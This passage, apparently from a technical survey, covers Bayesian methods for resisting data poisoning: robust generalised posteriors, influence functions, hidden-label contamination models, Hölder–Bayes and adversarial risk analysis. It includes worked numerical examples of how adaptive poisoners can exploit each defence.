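As in Huber's estimator, no observation can then pull with a strength greater than k. Because exp(−ρ) can be scaled into a probability density, this is also an ordinary Bayesian posterior for anyone willing to assume that density.

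Kawakami and Hashimoto (2022), in *Approximate Gibbs sampler for Bayesian Huberized lasso*, use a smooth version of the loss for regression,

k²(√(1 + (r/k)²) − 1)

which corresponds to a hyperbolic distribution. Like the Student-t, this distribution is a mixture of normals with different variances, so standard sampling methods can handle it. Because it is a real likelihood, Kawakami and Hashimoto can also give the robustness setting a prior and infer it from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

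The table compares the three methods at typical settings. The first three rows show an observation's pull as a share of its pull under a normal likelihood. The last row shows how many clean, normally distributed records each method needs, in large samples, to match the precision of the mean of 100 such records.

| | Student-t, ν = 4 | Huber, k = 1.345 | Density power, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 1 standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
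| Weight at 3 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Weight at 6 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.0001 |
| Clean records needed | 108 | 105 | 119 |

The single value at 1,000 moves the centre of the Huber posterior by about 0.02 and does not move the density-power posterior. The more careful poisoner's attack, which raises ten of the 100 observations by 3 each, moves the mean by 0.3, the Huber posterior by about 0.18 and the density-power posterior by about 0.08.

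### The coarsened posterior

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, keep the likelihood unchanged and change what the analyst conditions on. An ordinary posterior assumes that the model produced exactly the observed data, which is false if someone has tampered with them. The coarsened posterior assumes only that the model produced some unseen clean dataset whose distribution lies within a distance R of the observed data's distribution. Miller and Dunson describe this as valid Bayesian inference from limited information.

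They mostly measure distance by relative entropy, which compares two distributions through the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Since the analyst rarely knows R, they give it an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The coarsened posterior is then approximately

π(θ) × [f(x₁ | θ) × … × f(xₙ | θ)]^ζ, where ζ = 1/(1 + n/α)

The effective sample size falls from n to nζ, which never exceeds α however much data the analyst collects. If the tampering is likely to shift a normal mean by about δ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, a reasonable choice is α = 2σ²/δ².

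In one example, an experimenter wants to know whether a success rate is exactly one half, but corruption has shifted the observed rate to 0.51. With enough data, the ordinary posterior probability that the rate is one half approaches zero. The coarsened posterior, set to tolerate shifts of about 0.02, still favours one half. When the observed rate is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects one half once the sample is large enough.

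The method protects against false confidence, but it does not move the estimate back, because raising the whole likelihood to one power weakens good and bad records equally. If the analyst correctly anticipates a shift of 0.3 in the earlier example, where ten observations were raised by 3, α is about 22 and the 100 records count as about 18. The 95 percent interval then runs from about −0.16 to 0.76. It is still centred on 0.3, but it now includes the original estimate of 0. If one value is 1,000 instead, the interval is just as wide but centred around 10, so it is useless.

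Relative entropy is part of the problem, because a single value at 1,000 puts the data very far from any normal distribution with a mean near 0. Miller and Dunson prove that a coarsened posterior is stable under any corruption that is small in the chosen distance. One alternative they name, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, compares cumulative frequencies, so changing one record in 100 moves the data by at most 0.01, whatever the new value. An analyst who used it would lose the convenient power formula and need slower computation.

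The other drawback is excessive caution. Miller and Dunson simulated regression data with a slightly curved true relationship and fitted a straight-line model to them. With 10,000 records, the ordinary 95 percent intervals missed the true values of three of the six coefficients by a wide margin. The coarsened intervals contained all six, but some were much wider than necessary.

### The posterior influence function

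The posterior influence function puts these comparisons on a common footing. It mixes a tiny share t of data at a single point x₀ into the sample and measures how fast the posterior density at each θ changes:

PIF(x₀, θ) = the derivative of π(θ | (1 − t)Fₙ + tδ) with respect to t, at t = 0

Here Fₙ is the distribution of the observed sample and δ puts all its probability on x₀. A posterior is robust in this sense if the function stays below some fixed limit for every x₀ and θ.

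For a normal likelihood with variance 1, the formula that Marusic and colleagues derive simplifies to

PIF(x₀, θ) = n × π(θ | data) × (x₀ − x̄) × (θ − m)

where x̄ is the sample mean and m the posterior mean. The factor x₀ − x̄ has no upper limit, so a sufficiently distant point can have any effect at all. With a flat prior, the posterior mean itself changes at the rate x₀ − x̄.

With the Huber loss, moving θ by a distance d changes the loss on any observation by at most kd. This bound does not depend on the location of x₀, and the influence function stays finite. Marusic and colleagues generalise this to M-posteriors, which are built from any loss that defines one of Huber's M-estimators. The posterior influence function is bounded if the score and the prior density are bounded and one further condition holds. Either the loss must be convex and rise without limit, as the Huber loss does,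 or the prior must have thin enough tails. The density-power and Student-t losses flatten out, so they need a prior with thin enough tails. A convex loss whose score grows without limit always gives an unbounded influence function. Raising a normal likelihood to a power, as the coarsened posterior does, leaves its score unbounded.

The same work extends the breakdown point to posteriors. One bad record in n can move a normal posterior arbitrarily far. With a flat prior and the Huber loss, doing so takes half the data. With a normal prior and the Huber loss, the shift stays bounded even if the poisoner replaces every record, but the resulting posterior can still be useless. For example, with a standard normal prior, k = 1.345 and all 100 records moved far to the right, the posterior settles around 134. Marusic and colleagues consider unbreakable posteriors undesirable for bounded losses, because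 such a posterior cannot signal a catastrophic failure.

In large samples, an M-posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the corresponding estimator, so it has the same biases. On clean but skewed data, it can concentrate around the wrong value. In a simulation with 1,000 exponential observations, a Huber-type posterior was tightly concentrated above the true rate. Marusic and colleagues correct this bias by subtracting the average score that clean data would produce, which requires the analyst to know the shape of the clean distribution.

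### Choosing the power and the temperature

Raising the power γ makes a density-power estimate more resistant to outliers but less accurate on clean data. To estimate a normal mean as accurately as the sample mean does from 100 clean records, it needs 101 records at γ = 0.1, 106 at γ = 0.25, 119 at γ = 0.5 and 154 at γ = 1. An observation 6 standard deviations from the mean keeps a weight of 0.17 at γ = 0.1 and 0.01 at γ = 0.25. A defender who mainly fears gross outliers can therefore get most of the protection at γ = 0.25, with about 6 percent more data.

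A Bayesian normally compares settings by their evidence, the probability that each gives to the observed data. McAlinn and Takanashi show that this does not work for generalised posteriors, because adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data leaves the posterior unchanged but can multiply the supposed evidence by any factor. They recommend comparing settings by how well each predicts new data. But if the new data come from the same poisoned source, the comparison will favour settings that predict the poison well.

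The temperature β determines the width of a large-sample posterior but not its centre. The likelihood fixes this width in ordinary Bayesian inference, but other losses leave it undetermined. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the analyst must calibrate the weight on the loss against the prior if the posterior is to keep its probabilistic meaning. With 100 clean observations, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the density-power posterior gives a 95 percent interval of about ±0.33 around the estimate, whereas the estimate's actual sampling variability corresponds to only ±0.21. Setting β to about 2.4 makes the two agree. The Huber posterior with k = 1.345 is only about 8 percent too wide at β = 1.

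In practice the analyst has to estimate the right β. One method that McAlinn and Takanashi describe, the loss-likelihood bootstrap, matches the posterior's spread to the variability of the loss-based estimate. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, offer a formula that needs no repeated fitting. It is based on the loss's dependence on the units of measurement. For example, recording weights in grams instead of kilograms divides every density by 1,000 and so shrinks the density-power loss. For a single variable, the formula sets β to the sample standard deviation raised to the power γ, which cancels this effect.

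The formula is convenient, but a poisoner can exploit it. One value of 1,000 among 100 observations raises the sample standard deviation from 1 to about 100. At γ = 0.5, this multiplies β by 10 and shrinks the interval from about 0.33 to about 0.10 on either side, half the width that the estimate's actual variability justifies. The outlier doesn't move the estimate, but it makes the stated confidence too high. Fujisawa and colleagues note that an analyst can substitute a more robust measure of spread, and a defender who expects poisoning should do so.

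### Bounded influence and a deliberate poisoner

A bounded influence function limits only the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues make this criticism themselves, and it matters when a substantial share of the data is poisoned. For the density-power posterior with γ = 0.5, extrapolating from the influence function suggests that 10 percent poison can move the centre by at most 0.16 in large samples, but the true maximum is 0.18. At 30 percent, the extrapolated maximum is 0.47 and the true maximum is 0.74.

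With 10 percent of the data poisoned, an attacker who knows the settings in the table can move any of the three posteriors by about 0.18. Against the Huber posterior, the attacker can place the poison at any distant location. The most effective location is 2 standard deviations beyond the estimated centre against the Student-t posterior, and about 1.4 against the density-power posterior. Points this close to the centre look unremarkable, and the weights barely reduce their influence. Still, 0.18 is not much worse than the shift of 0.14 that no method can avoid.

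The stated uncertainty is the more serious problem. With 10,000 records, a calibrated density-power posterior under this attack has an interval of about 0.18 ± 0.02, far from the true value of 0. More data narrow the interval without making it more accurate. Capping the effective sample size, as the coarsened posterior does, would widen it, but to set the cap the defender has to guess how large a shift the poisoner can cause, which is much the same as guessing ε.

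Researchers developed these methods to handle accidental errors and imperfect models. Miller and Dunson analyse infant birthweights, and *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* applies their method to mutation data. Marusic and colleagues show that a normal model splits three skewed clusters into five, while a Huber version finds three. They also corrupt film ratings with random values to imitate households that share an account. None of these tests involves an attacker who tailors the corruption to the method.

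Rios Insua and colleagues, who favour modelling the attacker's decisions, point out the same gap. They observe that work on Bayesian robustness to errors in the likelihood concerns random or imprecise perturbations, whereas an attacker's are purposeful. They still suggest that Miller and Dunson's ideas could help to protect learning algorithms against attack, since ignoring an adversary is one way of getting the model wrong.

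Robust Bayesians can reply that their guarantees do not depend on why the data are bad. Fujisawa and colleagues work in the Huber contamination model with a fixed ε below one half, and they let the bad data come from any distribution Q. Their method, which also infers the share of bad data, settles in large samples on values whose squared distance from the truth is at most a constant times

ε × (the average of f(x | θ)^γ over the bad data)

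The second factor, the tail overlap, is large when the bad data lie where the fitted model puts substantial probability. When this overlap is small, a large ε does little harm, whether the bad data come from a broken sensor or a saboteur.

The reply is sound but limited, because a poisoner chooses Q and therefore the tail overlap. At γ = 0.5, apart from a constant, the overlap is 0.0001 for poison 6 standard deviations out and 0.61 for poison at 1.4. An adaptive attacker has reason to choose the second location, where the bound is much weaker, while accidental errors would fall there only by chance. The bound also assumes independent draws from the mixture, so it does not cover an adversary who inspects the sample first.

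The bound also does not cover deletion attacks, because every record that remains is genuine. The weights still help somewhat, since extreme records already had little influence on the estimate. Cutting the top 5 percent of a normal sample lowers the mean by 0.11 standard deviations and the density-power estimate by about 0.06. An attacker who knows that γ = 0.5 can lower the estimate by about 0.08 by instead removing the 5 percent of records that lie about 1.4 standard deviations above the centre.

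In regression, Kawakami and Hashimoto's Bayesian version of the Huber loss has the same weakness that Pensia and colleagues describe for the original. If the poisoner controls the inputs as well as the responses, the score for a slope is unbounded, so the guarantee of bounded influence fails.

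## Inferring how many points are bad and which ones

Discounting limits the harm that implausible records can do, but it doesn't show how many records are bad or which ones to investigate. Filters such as TRIM produce a list of suspect records, but the defender has to choose the list's length beforehand. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* criticises most regression defences for assuming that the defender knows what share of the data is poisoned, and proposes BayesClean, which instead rejects points based on the model's predictive variance.

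Bayesian sanitization treats the amount of poison as unknown and infers it from the data. It gives each record a probability of being bad rather than labelling it good or bad. A record with a 30 percent probability can stay in the training data at a reduced weight while someone checks where it came from. The final estimate also reflects the uncertainty about which records are bad.

### A hidden label for each record

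The standard model gives each record a hidden label, zᵢ, which is 1 if the record is bad and 0 if it is good. Each label is 1 with probability ε. Good records come from the clean model p(x | θ), and bad ones from a second distribution, q(x). This is Huber's contamination model, except that the analyst has to write down what the bad data look like. Bayes' rule then gives

P(zᵢ = 1 | xᵢ) = εq(xᵢ) / [(1 − ε)p(xᵢ | θ) + εq(xᵢ)]

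Suppose good records follow a normal distribution, N(0,1), and bad ones follow N(0,10²), which has the same mean but ten times the standard deviation. The table shows the probability that a record is bad.

| Distance from the centre | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 15% |
| 3 | 31% | 68% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% |

The assumed amount of poison hardly affects whether a record at 4 is judged bad, but it makes a large difference for records at 2 and 3. Each record's weight in the estimate of θ is roughly proportional to its probability of being good, so a record at 4 has almost no effect on the estimate.

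There are 2^N ways to label N records as good or bad, but the analyst doesn't have to enumerate them. *Data analysis recipes* (Hogg, Bovy and Lang, 2010), a guide to fitting lines for scientists, shows that summing over one record's label gives that record the likelihood (1 − ε)p + εq, and that the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The analyst only has to explore θ, ε and the few parameters that describe q.

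*Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (2026) credits the model to the statisticians Box and Tiao and describes its routine use at KSTAR, a fusion experiment. The software averages each measurement channel's probability of being bad over the posterior for the plasma profile, and reports it next to the fit. Operators fix the mixture's settings because fixed values are stable in unattended runs. Measurements that scatter by 2 to 3 standard deviations keep nearly their full weight. That is sensible for faulty sensors, but it would also help a poisoner who stayed within that range.

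A label can also apply to a source instead of a single record. In the example with ε = 0.05, one record at 3 has a 31 percent chance of being bad. If two such records come from the same account, and an account is either wholly honest or wholly bad, the probability that both are bad rises to 80 percent.

### A prior for the amount

The usual prior for ε is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it has the weight of a + b labelled records. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it gives even odds that most of the data are bad. Beta(1, 19) has a mean of 5 percent and gives only a 1.4 percent chance that ε exceeds 20 percent. A defender can use such a prior as a soft version of the cap in the minimax approach, because the estimate can still rise above 20 percent if many accounts turn out to be compromised.

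*A Robust BGe Score for Gaussian Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2026) uses this prior in a method for working out which variables depend on which. As in the example above, its bad records share the centre of the good ones but have a larger spread. The spread gets a prior too. An analyst can fit a model of this kind by repeating three steps many times:

1. Given the current θ and ε, draw a label for each record using its probability of being bad.
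2. Given the labels, draw ε from a Beta distribution with parameters a plus the number of bad records and b plus the number of good ones.
3. Given the labels, draw θ from its posterior, using q for the records with bad labels.

The share of rounds in which a record is labelled bad is its probability of being bad, averaged over the uncertainty in θ and ε.

If 30 of 1,000 records are clearly bad, a Beta(1, 19) prior and a flat prior both give an estimate of about 3 percent for the fraction of bad records. Hogg and colleagues have such cases in mind when they call the choice of priors "the least of one's problems" in pruning bad data. The prior matters more when poison overlaps with honest data, because it is then uncertain which records are bad.

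The inference also depends on the model of the clean data. When Hogg and colleagues halve the stated measurement errors in a 20-point example, the inference about the share of bad points becomes much worse. An analyst who expects too little scatter will mistake ordinary scatter for contamination.

*Bayesian Node-Level Outlier Detection for Graph Signals* (2026) gives every record its own probability of being bad, each with its own Beta prior. If all the priors have the same fixed parameters, averaging over them gives every record the same prior probability, a/(a + b), and the analyst can no longer learn anything about a common ε from the records. Separate priors are useful when the defender has a reason to vary them, such as trusting a ten-year-old account more than one opened yesterday.

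### The trouble with describing bad data

The weak point of the mixture model is specifying q, the distribution of the bad points. Hogg and colleagues admit that their normal distribution for these points must be wrong in detail, but argue that the benefit comes from modelling them at all, even inaccurately. Fujisawa and colleagues object that it is inherently difficult to write a probability model for observations that are, by definition, unanticipated.

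For gross errors, Hogg and colleagues are largely right. With ε = 0.05, a record at 4 has a 96 percent probability of being bad if q has a standard deviation of 5, and 88 percent if the standard deviation is 20. But if the analyst tries to express complete ignorance by making q extremely wide, the probability falls to 61 percent at a standard deviation of 100 and 14 percent at 1,000, because a wider q gives less probability to values near 4. Related tests have the same problem. *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix-variate Models* (2025) gives examples in which one setting determines whether an observation counts as an outlier, and connects this to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a vaguer alternative makes the original hypothesis appear more probable.

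A poisoner can exploit a fixed q. Suppose the analyst estimates θ but keeps ε at 0.05 and q's standard deviation at 10, and the poisoner controls 10 percent of the data. The poison does the most damage about 2.9 standard deviations from the true centre. Under the model, each poisoned record there has only about a 15 percent chance of being bad, and the poison moves the estimate by about 0.27. The ordinary mean would move by 0.29, so the mixture hardly helps. The three robust posteriors in the previous section move by at most 0.18 when 10 percent of the data are bad.

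Hogg and colleagues let the data determine the centre and spread of q, which would expose this attack because the poison forms a tight cluster. Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, go further and train a neural network to learn q. For a given input, one part of the network predicts the correct answer, another gives the probability that the record is bad, and a third describes what bad answers look like. The network trains on the mixture likelihood alone, without examples of known bad records. Training does not reward labelling everything bad, because q must also add up to one and therefore cannot give a high probability to every possible answer.

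Leeney and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after switching some labels in four pairs of classes. The network correctly identified the direction of all four switches. At corruption rates from 20 to 60 percent, it also classified images more accurately than networks trained with the four other losses tested. At 40 percent, it was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a network trained with a loss designed for noisy labels.

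These switches were random, not designed to defeat the method. In the classification version, the clean and bad components have the same mathematical form, so swapping them leaves the likelihood unchanged, and the defender cannot use it to tell which component is clean. The defender needs another assumption, such as that most records are good, and a targeted attack might violate it for the few inputs that matter.

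### Weights instead of labels

An earlier approach dispenses with q. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, raise each record's likelihood to an unknown power, its weight, and infer the weights along with θ:

π(θ, w | data) ∝ π(θ) × π(w) × p(x₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × p(xₙ | θ)^wₙ

The prior on the weights favours values near one. Reducing the weight of a badly fitting record raises the total because its log-likelihood is very negative, but the prior charges a price for doing so. The reduction pays only for records that are very improbable. With a gamma prior and the other quantities held fixed, the most probable weight is

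wᵢ = (a − 1) / (b − log p(xᵢ | θ))

where a and b are the prior's parameters. For a normal likelihood, this weight falls with the square of the distance, just as it does under a Student-t likelihood. Wang and colleagues nevertheless advise against the gamma prior in practice, since it also lets weights grow without limit. They prefer a Beta prior, which keeps every weight between zero and one.

In one simulation, a router normally waits about 5 time units for each packet of data, but about 50 during failures, which account for 25 percent of the records. An ordinary posterior for the normal waiting time centred near 18, with a misleadingly narrow spread. The reweighted posterior centred on 5, and the failure records had weights close to zero. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a million film ratings, with one weight per user. When they replaced films watched by 2 percent of the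 users with random ones, the reweighted model's predictions for other users did not get worse.

Some of the lowest weights on the unaltered ratings went to enthusiasts who watched films of every kind. In another simulation, the data mix men and women, and family history predicts colour blindness much more strongly in the men. The reweighted model still recovered the relationship for men when up to 40 percent of the sample were women, which Wang and colleagues present as success in finding the dominant pattern. But every record was genuine, so a defender who treated low weights as evidence of poison would discard information about women.

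The weights are also not probabilities that a record is bad, and the method doesn't estimate ε directly. Wang and colleagues suggest looking at the distribution of the weights, since two separate humps indicate that some records don't fit the model.

### Hölder–Bayes

Fujisawa and colleagues' method, Hölder–Bayes, estimates ε without a description of the bad data. It fits a scaled model, (1 − ε)p(x | θ), whose total probability is 1 − ε. The remaining ε is the share of the data that the model does not explain.

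An ordinary likelihood cannot estimate ε in this way. Multiplying every density by 1 − ε makes every record less probable, so the likelihood is always highest at ε = 0. Hölder–Bayes instead uses a loss from a family called Hölder divergences, which by default is a version of the density-power loss:

H(θ, ε) = γ(1 − ε)^(1+γ) C − (1 + γ)(1 − ε)^γ S

Here S is the average of p(x | θ)^γ over the observed records, and C is the value this average would have if all the data came from the model. For a fixed θ, the loss is smallest at

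ε = 1 − S/C

provided that this value is not negative. For a standard normal model with γ = 1, C is about 0.282. If a fifth of the records lie so far away that the model's density there is practically zero, only the other four-fifths contribute to S, which is about 0.226. The ratio is 0.8, so the formula gives ε = 0.2. A loss has to depend on the scale of the model for this to work. Fujisawa and colleagues point out that ε cancels out of one well-known relative of the density-power loss, which can therefore estimate θ but not the amount of contamination.

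The analyst puts a prior on both unknowns, flat for ε, and obtains a joint generalised posterior:

π(θ, ε | data) ∝ π(θ, ε) × exp{−βnH(θ, ε)}

Each draw from this posterior contains a value of θ and a value of ε. The suspects in that draw are the nε records (rounded to a whole number) that are least probable under the model with that θ. A record's detection score is the share of draws in which it is a suspect. Fujisawa and colleagues stress that this score is not the probability that the record is bad, because the method has no hidden labels and no q from which to calculate one.

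### How overlap hides poison

The estimate of ε is accurate only if the bad records lie where the clean model has little density. Let ε₀ be the true share of bad data and ρ the tail overlap, which is the average of p(x | θ)^γ over the bad records. With unlimited data and θ at its true value, the formula gives

ε₀(1 − ρ/C)

instead of ε₀. For a standard normal with γ = 1, suppose 20 percent of the records are bad and all of them lie 2 standard deviations from the centre. Then ρ is 0.054 and the estimate is about 16 percent. If they lie at 1 standard deviation, ρ is 0.242 and the estimate is about 3 percent.

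The estimate gets worse when the analyst also has to infer the centre, because the poison pulls the fitted centre towards itself and increases the overlap. With the standard deviation still fixed at 1, the estimate falls to about 15 percent for poison at 2 and to zero for poison at 1. A smaller γ also increases the relative overlap. At γ = 0.5, with θ at its true value, the estimate for poison at 2 is 11 percent.

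Underestimating the amount of poison also leads to errors about which records are bad. If 200 of 1,000 records are poisoned and placed at 2, and the estimate is 16 percent, the method selects the 160 least probable records. About 124 of these are poisoned and about 36 are honest records that lie further out, so the method misses about 76 poisoned records. If the poison is at 1, the method selects about 30 records, all of them honest, because about 250 honest records lie further from the centre than the poison does.

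### Simulations and cleaning tests

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on contamination that is much easier to see. In one simulation, the bad records formed a cluster about 7 standard deviations from the clean centre. In a regression simulation, the bad responses were 6 noise standard deviations too high. The estimates of ε tracked the true values up to 40 percent in both. In the regression with 40 percent contamination, the average estimate was 39.9 percent. Prediction error on clean test data stayed near the noise level of 1, compared with 2.60 for an ordinary Bayesian regression and 2.32 for one with a Student-t likelihood.

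The method is less informative when there is little or no poison. On uncontaminated data, estimated contamination averaged 6.1 percent in the first simulation and 3.5 percent in the second. Since ε cannot be negative, any uncertainty about it pushes the posterior mean above zero. The intervals were also wide. In one dataset of 1,000 records with 20 percent contamination, the 95 percent interval for the number of bad records ran from 94 to 314.

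The tests on real data used California house prices and two standard robot-arm datasets, kin8nm and pumadyn-32fh. Fujisawa and colleagues raised about 20 percent of the training responses by around 6 standard deviations and fitted a linear model. The table shows the average estimate of ε before and after they added these errors.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, no added errors | 2% | 5% | 10% |
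| House prices, 20% altered | 2% | 24% | 28% |
| kin8nm, no added errors | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| kin8nm, 20% altered | 3% | 21% | 22% |
| pumadyn-32fh, no added errors | 3% | 2% | 14% |
| pumadyn-32fh, 20% altered | 3% | 21% | 32% |

At γ = 0.5 the method worked well on the robot-arm data. At γ = 0.1 it gave nearly the same estimate whether or not a fifth of the responses were wrong. At γ = 1 it overestimated ε on two of the three datasets. Fujisawa and colleagues leave the automatic choice of γ as an open problem, so the defender has to choose γ instead of ε, and that choice can change the answer just as much. They also interpret ε as the share of records that don't fit the model, which can include honest records if a straight line is too simple for the data.

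They then used the estimates to clean the data, deleting the least probable records and refitting an ordinary Bayesian regression. On kin8nm this reduced the test error from 0.384 to 0.204, the same as for an "oracle" that deleted an equal number of records but was given the list of altered records. Three general-purpose outlier detectors, set to delete the same number, left errors between 0.281 and 0.350, and at best about half of the records a detector deleted had been altered. The detectors looked for unusual combinations of inputs and responses without using the regression model, whereas the added errors stood out mainly as large prediction errors.

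### Deleting records or averaging over the labels

The cleaning tests use the probabilities to decide whether to keep or remove each record. The mixture model instead keeps every record and averages over the possible labels. Hogg and colleagues prefer averaging to sigma clipping, the astronomers' habit of removing points beyond some number of standard deviations. They object that clipping is only a procedure and doesn't follow from a model of the data.

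A sharp cut-off also lets a poisoner move the estimate further. In the example with ε = 0.05, a rule that deletes any record more likely to be bad than good has its cut-off at about 3.26 standard deviations. Because records just inside the cut-off keep their full influence, a poisoner who controls 10 percent of the data and places it there can move the estimate by about 0.37, compared with 0.27 if the analyst averages over the labels.

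Deletion also makes honest data look less variable than they are. If an analyst removes every point more than 2 standard deviations from the mean of a clean normal sample, about 5 percent of the data, the standard deviation falls by 12 percent. A nominal 95 percent prediction interval based on the smaller figure contains only about 91.5 percent of new observations.

The house-price test shows a similar effect. Both Hölder–Bayes and the oracle deleted all the altered records plus about 660 honest ones. The oracle chose the honest ones at random, while Hölder–Bayes deleted those that the model predicted worst. After the refit, 95 percent prediction intervals contained 94.6 percent of the test prices for the oracle but only 89.1 percent for Hölder–Bayes. Hölder–Bayes also had a higher average test error, 1.00 against 0.72, mostly because of one test record with an extreme input value. The refitted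 model predicted a price of −124 for this record, whose true price was 3.5. The robust fit had already predicted −111 before any records were removed, so deletion was not the only cause of the error.

Averaging requires a joint model of the good-or-bad labels and everything else, whereas a cleaned dataset works with any training method. When bad records are far from the good ones, most labels are nearly certain and the two approaches give similar results. Otherwise, a defender who deletes records can at least use the uncertainty about ε to decide how many to remove. On kin8nm, deleting the number at the lower end of the 95 percent interval removed no honest records but missed 12 percent of the altered ones. Deleting the number at the upper end caught 99.9 percent of the altered records, but 14 percent of the deleted records were honest.

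## Forecasting what the poisoner will choose

Hidden-label models can infer that 30 records are bad, but they don't represent the attacker's reasons for planting 30 rather than 300. Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) starts with those reasons. The defender writes down the attacker's decision problem, puts probabilities on the parts that only the attacker knows, and solves it to forecast the attack.

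*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) presented the approach as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory, intended for counterterrorism and corporate competition. The underlying idea dates from 1982, when Kadane and Larkey, and separately Raiffa, proposed a Bayesian approach to games. A player who doesn't know what an opponent will do can assign probabilities to the opponent's move, just as for any other uncertain quantity.

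### Why a poisoner is partly predictable

Many poisoners have aims that a defender can guess. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, imagine a regulator who uses a survey of radon levels to decide whether a house needs expensive work, and a developer who would rather not pay for it. The developer wants to change one decision, and wrecking the whole survey would bring no extra benefit and would attract attention. A defender who knows this can treat many attacks within a worst-case bound as unlikely.

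Conventional risk analysis also assigns probabilities to bad events, but it treats them like natural hazards, which don't adapt to defences. A poisoner who learns of a stricter filter may send less poison, send a different kind or give up. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes the inability to represent an opponent who thinks strategically as the main weakness of conventional methods in security.

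### Planted reports: a worked forecast

Suppose a website trains a fraud detector on reports from users, and an attacker can plant 0, 5 or 10 false ones. If the website's filter misses them, the attacker gains G from 5 reports or 2G from 10. If the filter catches them, it removes the whole batch, and the attacker loses an account worth 1. A lenient filter catches a batch of 5 with probability 0.1 and a batch of 10 with probability 0.4. An attacker who knows these chances expects to gain

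0.9G − 0.1 from planting 5 reports

0.6 × 2G − 0.4 = 1.2G − 0.4 from planting 10

and nothing from staying out. The best choice is to stay out if G is below about 0.11, to plant 5 if G is between 0.11 and 1, and to plant 10 if G is above 1.

The defender doesn't know G. If the defender considers every value from 0 to 2 equally likely, the probabilities of the three choices are about 0.06, 0.44 and 0.50. A random utility is a distribution like this one for G, which expresses the defender's uncertainty about what the attacker values.

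Now suppose the website switches to a strict filter, which catches 5 reports with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.8. The expected gain falls to 0.7G − 0.3 for planting 5 and 0.4G − 0.8 for planting 10. Planting 10 is worse than planting 5 for every value of G.

| Filter | Stays out | Plants 5 | Plants 10 | Average number of false reports that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6% | 44% | 50% | 5.00 |
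| Strict | 21% | 79% | 0% | 2.75 |

Attackers adapt to the defence, and a fixed contamination fraction cannot account for this. A defender who assumes at most 10 poisoned reports has to prepare for 10 under either filter. Using attacks made under the lenient filter to forecast results under the strict one gives an average of 2.56 false reports getting through. That forecast is too low because attackers who would have planted 10, and usually lost them all, switch to batches of 5 that usually get through.

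To choose a filter, the defender also needs to know how much loss each one's mistakes cause. Suppose every false report that gets through is a loss of 1 to the website, and the strict filter also discards some honest reports, for a total loss of 2. The expected loss is then 5.00 with the lenient filter and 4.75 with the strict one, so the strict filter is slightly better.

The forecast depends on the attacker's appetite for risk as well as on G. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which introduced an ARA method for classifiers called ACRA, sets the attacker's utility to exp(ρ × payoff), where a larger ρ means a greater appetite for risk, and gives ρ a probability distribution as well. With ρ = 1 in the example, the chance that the attacker plants 10 reports rises from 50 to 84 percent under the lenient filter and from 0 to 42 percent under the strict one. The strict filter is still the better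 choice, with an expected loss of about 4.5 against 5.6 for the lenient filter.

Defenders rarely know enough to specify an exact distribution for the attacker's utility. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) scale utilities to between 0 and 1 and give each a Beta distribution. If the defender knows only which outcomes the attacker prefers, the simulation can discard any draw that ranks those outcomes in the wrong order.

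### When each side knows the other's aims

Game theorists usually solve such problems by assuming common knowledge, which means that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, both know that they both know them, and so on.

In a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first and the attacker responds after seeing the defence. Rios Insua and colleagues point out that the defender still has to know the attacker's aims, although the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's. In the website example, the defender therefore has to use a single value for G. The natural choice is the average, 1, which is exactly where an attacker facing the lenient filter switches from 5 reports to 10. If G is 0.9, the defender's loss is 4.5 with the lenient filter and 5.5 with the strict one. If G is 1.1, the loss is 6 with the lenient filter and still 5.5 with the strict one, so a small error in G reverses the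 choice of filter. Rios Insua and colleagues cite work showing that solutions based on single estimates of preferences and beliefs can be unstable in this way, and that ARA solutions tend to be steadier because they average over the uncertainty.

If the attacker can't see the filter, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. Suppose G is 1.5. The attacker's best reply to the lenient filter is to plant 10 reports, and the website's best reply to 10 reports is the strict filter. But the attacker's best reply to the strict filter is to plant 5, and the website's best reply to 5 is the lenient filter. In the only equilibrium, therefore, both sides choose at random. The website uses the strict filter about 14 percent of the time, and the attacker plants 10 reports a third of the time and 5 otherwise.

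The attacker's one-third depends on the website's losses, because it is the share that makes the two filters equally good for the website. To behave as the equilibrium predicts, the attacker would have to know how much the website loses when it discards an honest report. Rios Insua and colleagues consider such assumptions unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. Gallego and colleagues note that these assumptions were questioned even in the 2004 paper that first treated spam filtering as a game.

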